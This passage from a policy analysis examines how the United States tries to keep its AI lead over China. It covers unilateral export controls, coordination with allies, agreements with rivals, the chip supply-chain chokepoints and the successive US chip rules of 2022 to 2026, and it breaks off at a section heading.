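# Unilateral and Multilateral Strategies for Keeping an AI Lead over Rival States

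## What an AI lead is and three ways to keep one

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI), with China second, and successive US administrations have worked since 2018 to keep that lead. Their main tool is the export control, a law that forbids firms to sell certain goods abroad without permission. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the controls as a way both to sustain the US lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's efforts to build its own.

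An AI lead is how far one country is ahead of another in AI. Analysts express it as a ratio (of computing power, for example) or as the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Governments want a lead to give them an asymmetric advantage, meaning options, especially military ones, that the rival lacks. A leader can try to keep its lead by acting alone to deny the rival technology, by agreeing on common controls with allies, or by making an agreement with the rival itself. How well each strategy works depends on the kind of lead and how long it has to last.

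### Four kinds of lead

A country that "leads in AI" may have the best models, own the most computing power, be able to make the best chips, or get the most use out of AI in its economy and armed forces. People often treat these as the same thing, although a country's rank in one is a poor predictor of its rank in the others.

Models are the trained systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee in April that China's best models were several months or more behind the best American ones. The gap is much wider in compute, the processing power used to train and run models. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

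China is only months behind the US in models, with a fifth of the compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains this by comparing China to a firm with few production lines. Such a firm can still make one excellent product if it gives that product priority, but it cannot make many products at once, experiment freely, or supply a large market. In the same way, China can put enough chips behind a few flagship models to stay close and still lack the chips to run AI for millions of businesses. RAND's forecast that China would match US models during 2025 was too early by Chan's account, but the comparison still explains why the gap in models is a bad measure of the gap in compute.

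The ability to make chips is also different from owning them. American firms own most of the world's AI chips and design the best ones, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them. China owns far fewer but is building up its own production. Chan cites an estimate that Chinese firms supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, a market in which the American designer Nvidia held at least 90 percent before 2023. A country can therefore be far behind in compute today while gaining in the manufacturing capacity that will determine how much it has in ten years.

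The United States looks weakest in its use of AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans use AI, which ranks the country 21st even though it makes the best models. The United Arab Emirates, which has a small fraction of America's compute, ranks first with 70.1 percent. However, the United States was ahead of China, by 26.3 percent to 15.4 percent, in an earlier edition of the ranking reported in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data from its own products, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is thin.

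Counting users also misses the uses that worry defence ministries. CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race?* calls Ukraine the fastest adopter of battlefield AI because its drones can find their targets despite Russian jamming, though Ukraine leads in neither models nor compute. China's strength is in robots. Unitree, a single firm, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chan doubts that American robot makers can scale up production as fast.

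### Two senses of "lasting"

A lead can last because the follower only matches the leader's pace, which keeps the gap constant, or because the gap grows. US policy has aimed first at a constant gap and then at a growing one. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the older policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He announced that the country would now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

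In practice, the difference is whether Washington raises its limit on chip exports as chips improve. Raising the limit with each new generation of chips keeps the gap steady, because China can always buy chips of about the same age. If the limit stays fixed, the gap widens with every generation, at least until China can make better chips than it is allowed to buy.

Some arithmetic shows how a ratio relates to a time. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. Take that figure from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and suppose that the savings reach both countries. If the leader spends *r* times as much as the follower on a training run, the follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where

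4^*t* = *r*, or *t* = log *r* / log 4.

A fourfold advantage is then worth one year, and a sixteenfold advantage two. Each extra year requires the leader to quadruple its advantage again, so a lead is expensive to lengthen. If efficiency improves faster, the same advantage gives a shorter lead. The formula is crude because it treats spending as the only difference between the two sides. A follower that copies the leader's methods, or concentrates its chips on one model, will do better than expected from its national total. A follower that cannot buy the newest chips misses part of the yearly saving and will do worse.

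Those who think a constant lead of some months is worth the effort usually believe that the leader can turn it into something permanent. Amodei argues that AI more capable than almost all people will need millions of chips, so if China cannot get them, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, he writes, their temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presents this only as a possibility, and he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers.

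Suppose the leader builds a system that doubles the speed of AI research, and the follower builds the same system six months later. In those six months the leader makes a year's progress at the old pace. The follower is still six months behind, but those months now represent twice as much progress, and another doubling would increase the difference again. Segal sees the same process as a reason why countries outside the top two might never catch up. The process fails if the follower can steal or copy the results, or if research runs into limits that faster thinking does not remove, such as the number of chips available for experiments.

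The leader could also convert its lead into a decisive strategic advantage through military power, or into a commercial advantage if foreign customers come to depend on its products. Sceptics point to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes lasted only four years. This is good evidence that a determined rival can catch up quickly, but weaker evidence against conversion, because it does not show what Washington could have secured in those four years had it tried.

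### From chip design to data centre

Denial is possible only because so few firms can make the hardware AI runs on. The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut a buyer off.

Chipmaking begins with design, which American firms such as Nvidia and AMD dominate. Using market data from about 2021, Lin reports in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that American companies held 96 percent of the market for chip design software and 52 percent of the market for core designs that other firms license and build on. Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, held another 43 percent of the core design market. Lin still thinks design is hard to monopolise, because software and blueprints cross borders more easily than machines do, and China and several other countries already have their own chip designers.

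A fabrication plant, or fab, then turns the design into a chip. Machines lay thin films of material on a disc of silicon, print a circuit pattern on it, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, layer after layer. Lithography machines do the printing. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Each is about the size of a bus and costs around $150 million. ASML depends on two German suppliers. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide to the industry, lists Zeiss as the only maker of the optics and Trumpf as the only maker of the laser, and estimates that replacing Zeiss would take more than ten years.

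The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines also come mainly from ASML, with Nikon of Japan as the smaller supplier. They matter because China still buys them, and because its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has used them to make chips close to the leading edge by printing a single layer in several passes, though this is slow and spoils many chips. The main suppliers of the other machines in a fab are the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron, while the American firm KLA leads in inspection, according to Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?* A less well-known chokepoint is the machines that coat wafers with the light-sensitive layer on which lithography depends, 96 percent of which are sold by two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron.

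Most of this equipment serves one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, which makes 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips fast enough to keep it supplied with data. South Korean firms dominate this market. SK Hynix holds about 57 percent and Samsung 28, according to *The Machine Behind AI*, and the American firm Micron supplies the rest. Packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, takes place mostly in Taiwan. The finished chips go into data centres, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

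A high market share alone does not make a chokepoint. Japan has 88 percent of the market for wafer-handling machines, but these are fairly simple, and firms in several other countries, including China, also make them. Only ASML sells EUV machines. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, though commercial use is probably years away. The strongest chokepoint in the chain is therefore a Dutch machine with German parts, and the most important factories are Taiwanese. The United States cannot block access to either by controlling only exports from its own territory.

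### Licences, lists and the reach of US law

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides when a firm needs one. This may depend on the product, who will receive it, or how the buyer will use it. For some goods and destinations, the bureau starts from a presumption of denial, which makes the licence requirement effectively a ban.

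The Entity List is the bureau's list of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to supply a listed company, even with goods that other customers can buy freely. The Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei went on the list in May 2019. Any such list is limited because it covers only those it names. The Congressional Research Service notes that a leading Chinese memory maker remained unlisted in 2025 and could still buy American chipmaking tools, and that unlisted firms have passed equipment to listed ones.

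Neither instrument would do much about a chip that a Taiwanese firm makes in Taiwan. The United States controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad if they are made with, or contain, certain US technology. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, traces the rule to 1959 and finds that it caused little controversy for sixty years, while it covered military goods and satellites. The rule normally applies only if a product meets three tests, which concern what the product is, what technology went into making it, and where it is going.

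In 2020 the first Trump administration dropped the product-type test for sales to certain firms on the Entity List. *Out of Control* illustrates the result with Seagate, an Irish-incorporated maker of hard disk drives that used machines in Singapore to coat parts of its drives. The drives needed no licence for most buyers, and Singapore was an unrestricted destination for the machines. But the machines were a product of listed US technology, so Seagate broke US law when it sold the drives to Huawei.

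The rule covers almost all advanced chips because, as *United States Announces Export Controls* observes of the October 2022 controls, every high-end chip in the world has some direct or indirect connection to the United States. The United States can therefore use its position in design software and fab equipment to claim legal authority over chips that never enter the country. Lawyers call such a law extraterritorial because one state applies it to conduct in another's territory. International law allows this when the conduct threatens the security of the state applying the law. Teter accepts that defence for military goods and advanced chips but rejects it for laptops and cars. However, Teter finds that foreign governments have no effective court in which to contest the rule.

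### Three strategies and two meanings of "multilateral"

In unilateral denial, one state uses its own law to keep technology from a rival, including technology sold by firms in other countries. The October 2022 controls are the standard case, and CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes them as "unilaterally imposed". A government that acts alone can act at once and does not have to give up parts of its policy to win others over. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) presents the choice as one between acting immediately and taking more time to bring allies along. Acting before allies join risks backfill, in which firms in one country make the sales that another country has forbidden to its own firms.

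Allied controls are export controls that several supplier countries agree on and that each country enforces under its own law. The United States negotiated such controls with Japan and the Netherlands for chipmaking equipment. They can cover a Dutch or Japanese machine regardless of its American content, and Dutch or Japanese officials check the shipment.

An agreement with the rival, whether a treaty or something less formal, binds both the leader and the follower. It could, for example, cap the compute each side uses or forbid certain military uses of AI. The leader has to accept limits on itself and needs verification, a way to check that the other side complies. It must also plan for breakout, in which a party decides to cheat or leave and quickly exceeds the limits.

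The word "multilateral" can describe either export controls coordinated among allies or an agreement that includes the rival. This causes a good deal of confusion, because a person who favours "a multilateral approach" to AI could want tighter export controls or an end to them. *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (Vaughan and Feng, 2022) uses the word for cooperation among suppliers, whereas a multilateral treaty in arms control usually includes the rivals themselves. Allied controls need the consent of the Netherlands or Japan but can go ahead over China's objections, while an agreement with China has to offer China something in return for its consent.

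Some arrangements look like one strategy but work like another. Under the idea behind the MATCH Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, the United States would tell an ally to match its controls or see American law applied to the ally's firms anyway. If the ally complied, the result would look like allied controls, with a national law and national inspectors, but it would still rest on American power. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the ally would keep the controls if the threat went away. It would if it shared the fear of Chinese military AI, but it would have good reason to relax them if it had acted only to protect its companies.

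A treaty that freezes an unequal position is the other hard case. If the United States had five times China's compute and both agreed to build no more, the agreement would be voluntary, yet it would preserve the American lead as effectively as a working blockade. By the arithmetic above, a fivefold ratio gives a lead of about fourteen months. The lead would stay at that length as long as both sides complied and made equal use of improvements in method. The main difficulty with the idea is explaining why China would accept permanent second place.

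### Adoption as a rival to denial

Some analysts doubt that denial is the right route to a lead. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) divides American opinion into three camps, which favour control, diffusion and leverage. The control camp would keep the best chips and models within a small group of close allies. The diffusion camp wants as many countries as possible to adopt American technology quickly, because customers who have built on one country's cloud services and software find it costly to switch. The leverage camp would sell on conditions, such as strict data-centre security or a break with Huawei.

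Much of the case for diffusion comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compares AI to electricity. He argues that spreading such a technology widely through the economy mattered more for national power than inventing it first. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, uses Ding's example of Britain, which tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution and largely failed. Winter-Levy reports a similar argument that British controls on textile machinery mainly shrank the market for British firms.

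These cases are suggestive, but a steam engineer could leave the country with the knowledge in his head, and nobody can do that with an EUV machine and its suppliers. Ding's evidence also concerns the spread of a technology within a country's own economy. The further claim that foreign customers add to national power in the same way depends on how hard it is for them to switch. So far they seem willing to. Masoud cites a RAND estimate that China's share of the world market for AI chatbots rose from about 3 to about 13 percent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Chan finds that Chinese models, which developers can download for free, have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

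The US government has partly adopted this view. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack," from chips to applications, to willing allies. It also calls for stronger enforcement of the chip controls.

People on the two sides mostly disagree about how quickly AI will matter. If it will transform military power within a few years, delaying a rival by even a few months could be very valuable. If its effects will take decades to work through economies, as electricity's did, then markets and skills matter more and a delay of months makes little difference. The two sides' policies overlap more than the argument suggests, because serving foreign customers requires chips. RAND points out that a shortage of compute limits China's ability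 to sell AI services abroad as well as to train models at home. The United States can deny chips to China and sell them freely to most other countries. The aims of restricting China and winning customers conflict over sales to China itself and to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where a data centre full of American chips wins a customer but may also give Chinese firms a way around the controls.

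## Unilateral denial: the US controls and the argument for them

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to the whole of China. Until then it had relied mostly on the Entity List, which works only if officials know which buyers serve the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) attributes the change to military-civil fusion, China's effort to remove the barriers between its civilian and military industries. Because of this policy, a seller often cannot tell how a customer will use a product, so the bureau began to control the product itself, whoever the customer was.

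### The rule of October 2022

A chip needed a licence for export to China if it reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, which is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). This speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

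Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, narrowly met the thresholds for control. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The bureau reviewed most applications for such chips under a presumption of denial. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules so that the limits applied to chips made in Taiwan as well as those shipped from America.

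A ban on buying chips would achieve little if China could make them, so the rule covered production too. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese fab that made processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, and similar limits applied to memory chips. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to help such a fab, even with foreign goods that US law did not otherwise cover. The rule also covered chip designs leaving China, because a Chinese firm could otherwise have designed its own equivalent of the A100 and sent the files to TSMC for manufacture.

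The bureau allowed some exceptions to protect supply chains. It considered applications from plants in China with American or allied owners case by case, and a temporary licence let some factories in China keep making parts for use elsewhere.

### Redesigned chips and the rule of October 2023

Nvidia responded with the A800, a chip that kept the A100's computing performance but had slower links. It did the same with its next generation, selling the H800 in China in place of the H100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal. The bureau came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

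In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. Buyers could still get around the rule by using more of the weaker chips. Lowering the limit to 1,600 would have prevented this, but it would also have covered gaming chips and obsolete data-centre chips that the bureau didn't want to control. So the bureau added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Newer manufacturing methods fit more performance into the same area, so density shows roughly how advanced a chip is. A data-centre chip with a score of 1,600 or more now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. For chips somewhat below these limits, a seller to China had to notify the bureau 25 days ahead and get an expedited licence.

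Nvidia designed around these limits as well. The expedited licence applied to data-centre chips with a score of at least 2,400, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Links (gigabytes a second) | For China under the 2022 rule | For China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
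| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its links to other chips are 50% faster than the 2022 rule allowed on more powerful chips, and its memory is faster than the H100's. Generating text requires reading the model from memory repeatedly, so fast memory makes the H20 good at running models even though it is poor at training them. Neither rule limited memory speed.

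The 2023 rule also extended the 2022 limits, which had applied to China and Macau, to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to stop chips reaching China through third countries. For the first time, it also tied a control to the location of a buyer's headquarters. According to CSET, an application to send H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba would probably fail, while one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud would probably succeed. In Germany, which was not on the list, a buyer would need a licence only if its parent company was from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

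### Memory and machines in December 2024

By 2024 the most important gap in the controls concerned chips that China made for itself. Huawei was designing AI processors for production at home, but the processors needed high-bandwidth memory, which China still imported. On 2 December 2024 the bureau restricted memory that delivers more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre. All the high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded that limit. The bureau also restricted 24 further types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

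These corrections came late. The A800 was on sale for most of a year before the bureau stopped it, and Chinese companies could import high-bandwidth memory for 26 months after the first rule. CSET expected Chinese firms to rely on their stockpiles after October 2023, so each month's delay in closing a gap weakened the controls for some time afterwards.

### How the small yard grew

The Biden administration called its policy "small yard, high fence", meaning that it would guard a few technologies strictly and leave other trade alone. By October 2023, according to CSET, the bureau was relying on a "bigger yard" as well as a "higher fence".

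The yard grew because everything in it has a substitute. Buyers who cannot get a strong chip can use several weak ones, so the bureau had to lower its performance limit. Buyers who cannot import chips into China can install them in a subsidiary abroad or rent them from another company, so the controls spread to more countries and then to computing services. China can also try to make the chips itself, and the bureau has restricted machines, software, memory and the work of American engineers to prevent this. A government that wants to keep the yard small has to tolerate some workarounds, and in 2023 and 2024 the Biden administration chose to enlarge it instead.

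Even so, the controls were never a general embargo. China can buy older chips freely and still buys many DUV machines, and the bureau treats gaming chips more leniently than data-centre chips of the same power. In AI computing, however, the controls go well beyond their official purpose. The bureau justified the 2022 rule by citing nuclear weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. Those concerns would explain a ban on sales to weapons laboratories, but a ban on sales to a shopping company's data centre makes sense only if civilian compute is likely to reach the army, or if the aim is as large a lead as possible, as Sullivan announced in 2022.

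### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration at first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

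A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 put the decision on the H200 into regulation. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes it as a change from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. The exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test each shipment to confirm what the chips can do, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a list of any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

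The new policy covers chips with a score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. The H200 scores 15,832, nearly seven times as much as the H20. The next generation, Blackwell, remains under the presumption of denial. In effect, Washington has returned to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected, with a limit that rises as chips improve. Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will keep depending on them. Even if that is true, the sales could shorten the American lead, because the chips give Chinese developers computing power regardless of who designed them.

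### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can train models on rented chips. CSET pointed out in 2023 that they could still rent advanced chips from cloud companies based in the United States or in most other countries. It expected the bureau to deal with this within about a year, but the bureau took three years.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would abolish the rule, which left some doubt about whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed licences under the earlier 2023 rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security did not issue guidance confirming that these subsidiaries needed licences until 31 May 2026.

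The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes most of the gap that let Chinese companies rent access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that later take on such customers also need a licence, and those already serving them were given 90 days to get one. The document also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and notes that nobody ever enforced it.

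The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. No licence is needed if the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files reports. As a result, Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

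Chinese companies are still allowed to rent chips for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users. This exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can train other models, so someone has to check what the customer is running. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes another change, which makes it harder for chip factories to accept orders from designers that the US government has not approved. A factory must presume that an advanced processor falls under the controls, and the rule leaves it fewer ways to show otherwise.

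### The argument for acting alone

The case for unilateral denial rests on five premises.

1. Compute decides which country leads in AI.
2. The United States can cut China off from most of the compute it would otherwise have.
3. China cannot replace that compute until the lead has served its purpose.
4. Neither China's response nor the strain on alliances costs more than the lead is worth.
5. Washington will keep the policy in place for as long as the lead has to last.

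The argument needs all five premises. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the whole argument would have only about a one-in-three chance of being right, since 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33. But the premises affect one another. Painful Chinese retaliation, for example, makes Washington more likely to reverse the policy. The premises can also be partly true. A leaky embargo gives a smaller lead than a tight one, but that lead may still be worth having.

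Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, states the belief in compute about as strongly as anyone. In a statement printed in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), he describes an arms race in "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI, that runs on advanced chips, and says "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority." Amodei makes the more careful claim that the most capable systems will need millions of chips. But China's best models are only months behind with a fifth of the compute. The belief would gain support if the gap in models widened along with the gap in compute, or if China fell behind in the number of people and businesses its models can serve.

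The claim that the United States can cut China off should be judged by how much compute China has obtained despite the rules, through smuggling, rental and chips designed to fall just under the limits. The claim starts from the chokepoints, but legal authority over chips does not prevent smuggling.

The number and quality of the chips China's own factories make are better evidence of whether it can replace the American ones than market share is. Market share can mislead because Chinese firms' share of the Chinese market was bound to rise once American firms had to stop selling there, even if Chinese output had stayed the same.

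Advocates of the controls say least about their cost. Their best reply is that almost any commercial loss is worth bearing if AI decides military superiority, so the judgement about cost depends heavily on the judgement about compute. China's government says that the controls harm everyone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesman who warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Such statements are easy to make, and the real test is what China does with the materials that other countries need from it, and whether allied governments and companies follow American rules that cost them sales.

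Advocates of acting alone argue that negotiation takes time, which the rival uses to buy the technology that the controls would restrict. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the 2022 rule, it skipped the usual public comment period because of the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". It called the chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if a multilateral export control regime, a group of supplier countries, adopted one. The main such regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia, which could have blocked a control indefinitely. According to the bureau's summary, the controls on chipmaking equipment took effect the day it filed the rule, and the main chip controls took effect two weeks later. Japan and the Netherlands did not introduce their own equipment controls until the second half of 2023.

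The timing of the 2022 rule supports this argument, though less strongly for chips than the dates suggest. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the rule, and developers everywhere began to compete for chips. If Washington had spent that year negotiating, Chinese companies could have bought A100s and H100s without restriction. Under the rule they bought A800s and H800s instead, because the limit on link speed was badly chosen. Outside engineers might have pointed out this flaw if the bureau had asked for comments first. The months saved probably mattered more for chipmaking machines, which take a long time to order and install.

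### Will the policy last?

A president can change export controls as quickly as he can impose them. The H20 went from unrestricted to blocked to approved within seven months of 2025. A September 2025 rule extended the controls on listed companies to firms they own at least half of, to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. In November, as part of a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, unless the suspension is extended. The administration approved the H200 within weeks. A year later it tightened the rules again with the controls on data centres.

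The authorship of the latest rule also suggests that policy depends on who has the most influence within the administration. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual disclosure for an agency.

The formula for turning a compute ratio into a lead shows how much a reversal can shorten that lead. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, a follower that doubles its compute moves closer by log 2 / log 4, or half a year, whatever the starting ratio. Sales that doubled China's compute would therefore take six months off the American lead. A later ban would not undo this, because the chips would keep working for years. On-and-off controls may also combine the disadvantages of open sales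 and a ban, since China gets American chips while sales are allowed and still has a strong reason to build its own industry in case they stop.

The United States has been steadier in refusing to sell China its best AI chips at full strength, which it has done since 2022 under presidents of both parties. The disputes have been about older and weaker chips, and about how to stop evasion. This record supports the premise fairly well if the aim is to keep China about a generation behind, but poorly if the aim is to widen the gap every year, because that requires a fixed limit and Washington has already raised it.

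Many members of Congress, from both parties, want to take some of these decisions away from the president. Leaders of the effort in the Senate include Banks and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the matter when he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026. Supporters have put their proposals into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales* (Faisal, 2026).

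The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department could still license weaker chips such as the H200, but only after certifying to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, take up factory capacity or give unauthorised users remote access. The department could no longer give blanket approvals. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips abroad to combat smuggling. The MATCH Act targets allied sales of chipmaking equipment.

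The bills have become somewhat weaker as they moved through Congress. *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office, reported in July that senators had cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. It also reported strong opposition from the technology industry and silence from the administration. On 3 December, the sponsors got the consent of the last committee chairman they needed. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, attribute part of the momentum to revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has told Congress that he shared no sensitive information.

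On 8 December 2026, House Republicans released the final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes all three measures. The House could vote within days. The bill then needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

The OVERWATCH Act would protect the controls less than its supporters' language suggests. As WBIW reports, the act writes the administration's existing policy into law, including the H200 rule, so Congress would be accepting the relaxation of January 2026 along with the ban on stronger chips. The ban is also guaranteed for only 18 months. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, that period ends in June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office. Unless Congress renewed it, the ban would restrain only Trump, who already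 refuses to sell Blackwell chips, though it would prevent him from agreeing to their sale in a deal with Beijing during those 18 months.

Congress has also influenced the controls without passing a law. A bill from Banks that would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips passed the Senate in 2025 and went no further, but the administration included its main idea in the H200 rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the data-centre rule of November 2026 appeared when many people expected Congress to begin scrutinising chip policy closely. A president who wants to relax the controls therefore faces some resistance even without a statute, though it was not enough to stop the H200 sales.

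## Whether denial has widened the lead

After four years of controls, China has about a seventh of America's compute, yet its best models trail the best American ones by only about seven months. The controls have probably widened the gap in hardware, but by the autumn of 2026 they had not visibly widened the one in models, partly because Chinese companies found other ways to use American chips and learned from American models.

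### The gap at the end of 2026

The newest national compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and chip production data. It estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there, a ratio of about seven to one. The May 2025 figures of 75 and 15 percent give a ratio of five to one, but they describe the performance of computing clusters, so the difference may come from the method. Both sets of figures count chips by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysia's.

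Analysts usually measure the gap in models by how long Chinese developers take to match an American score. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured a shrinking gap for open models, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the institute's range as four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

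The lowest estimates of the American lead came after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat the newest American models at front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as level. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that AI is progressing faster, so a shorter lag can still hide a large difference in ability.

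Gaps measured in percent are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the choice of tests and do not convert into months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap fell from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and 3 percent by October. The same article cites a Stanford figure of 2.7 percent for March, when Bloomberg's figure was at least three times as high.

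The gap is much larger in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's range.

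### What a compute ratio is worth in months

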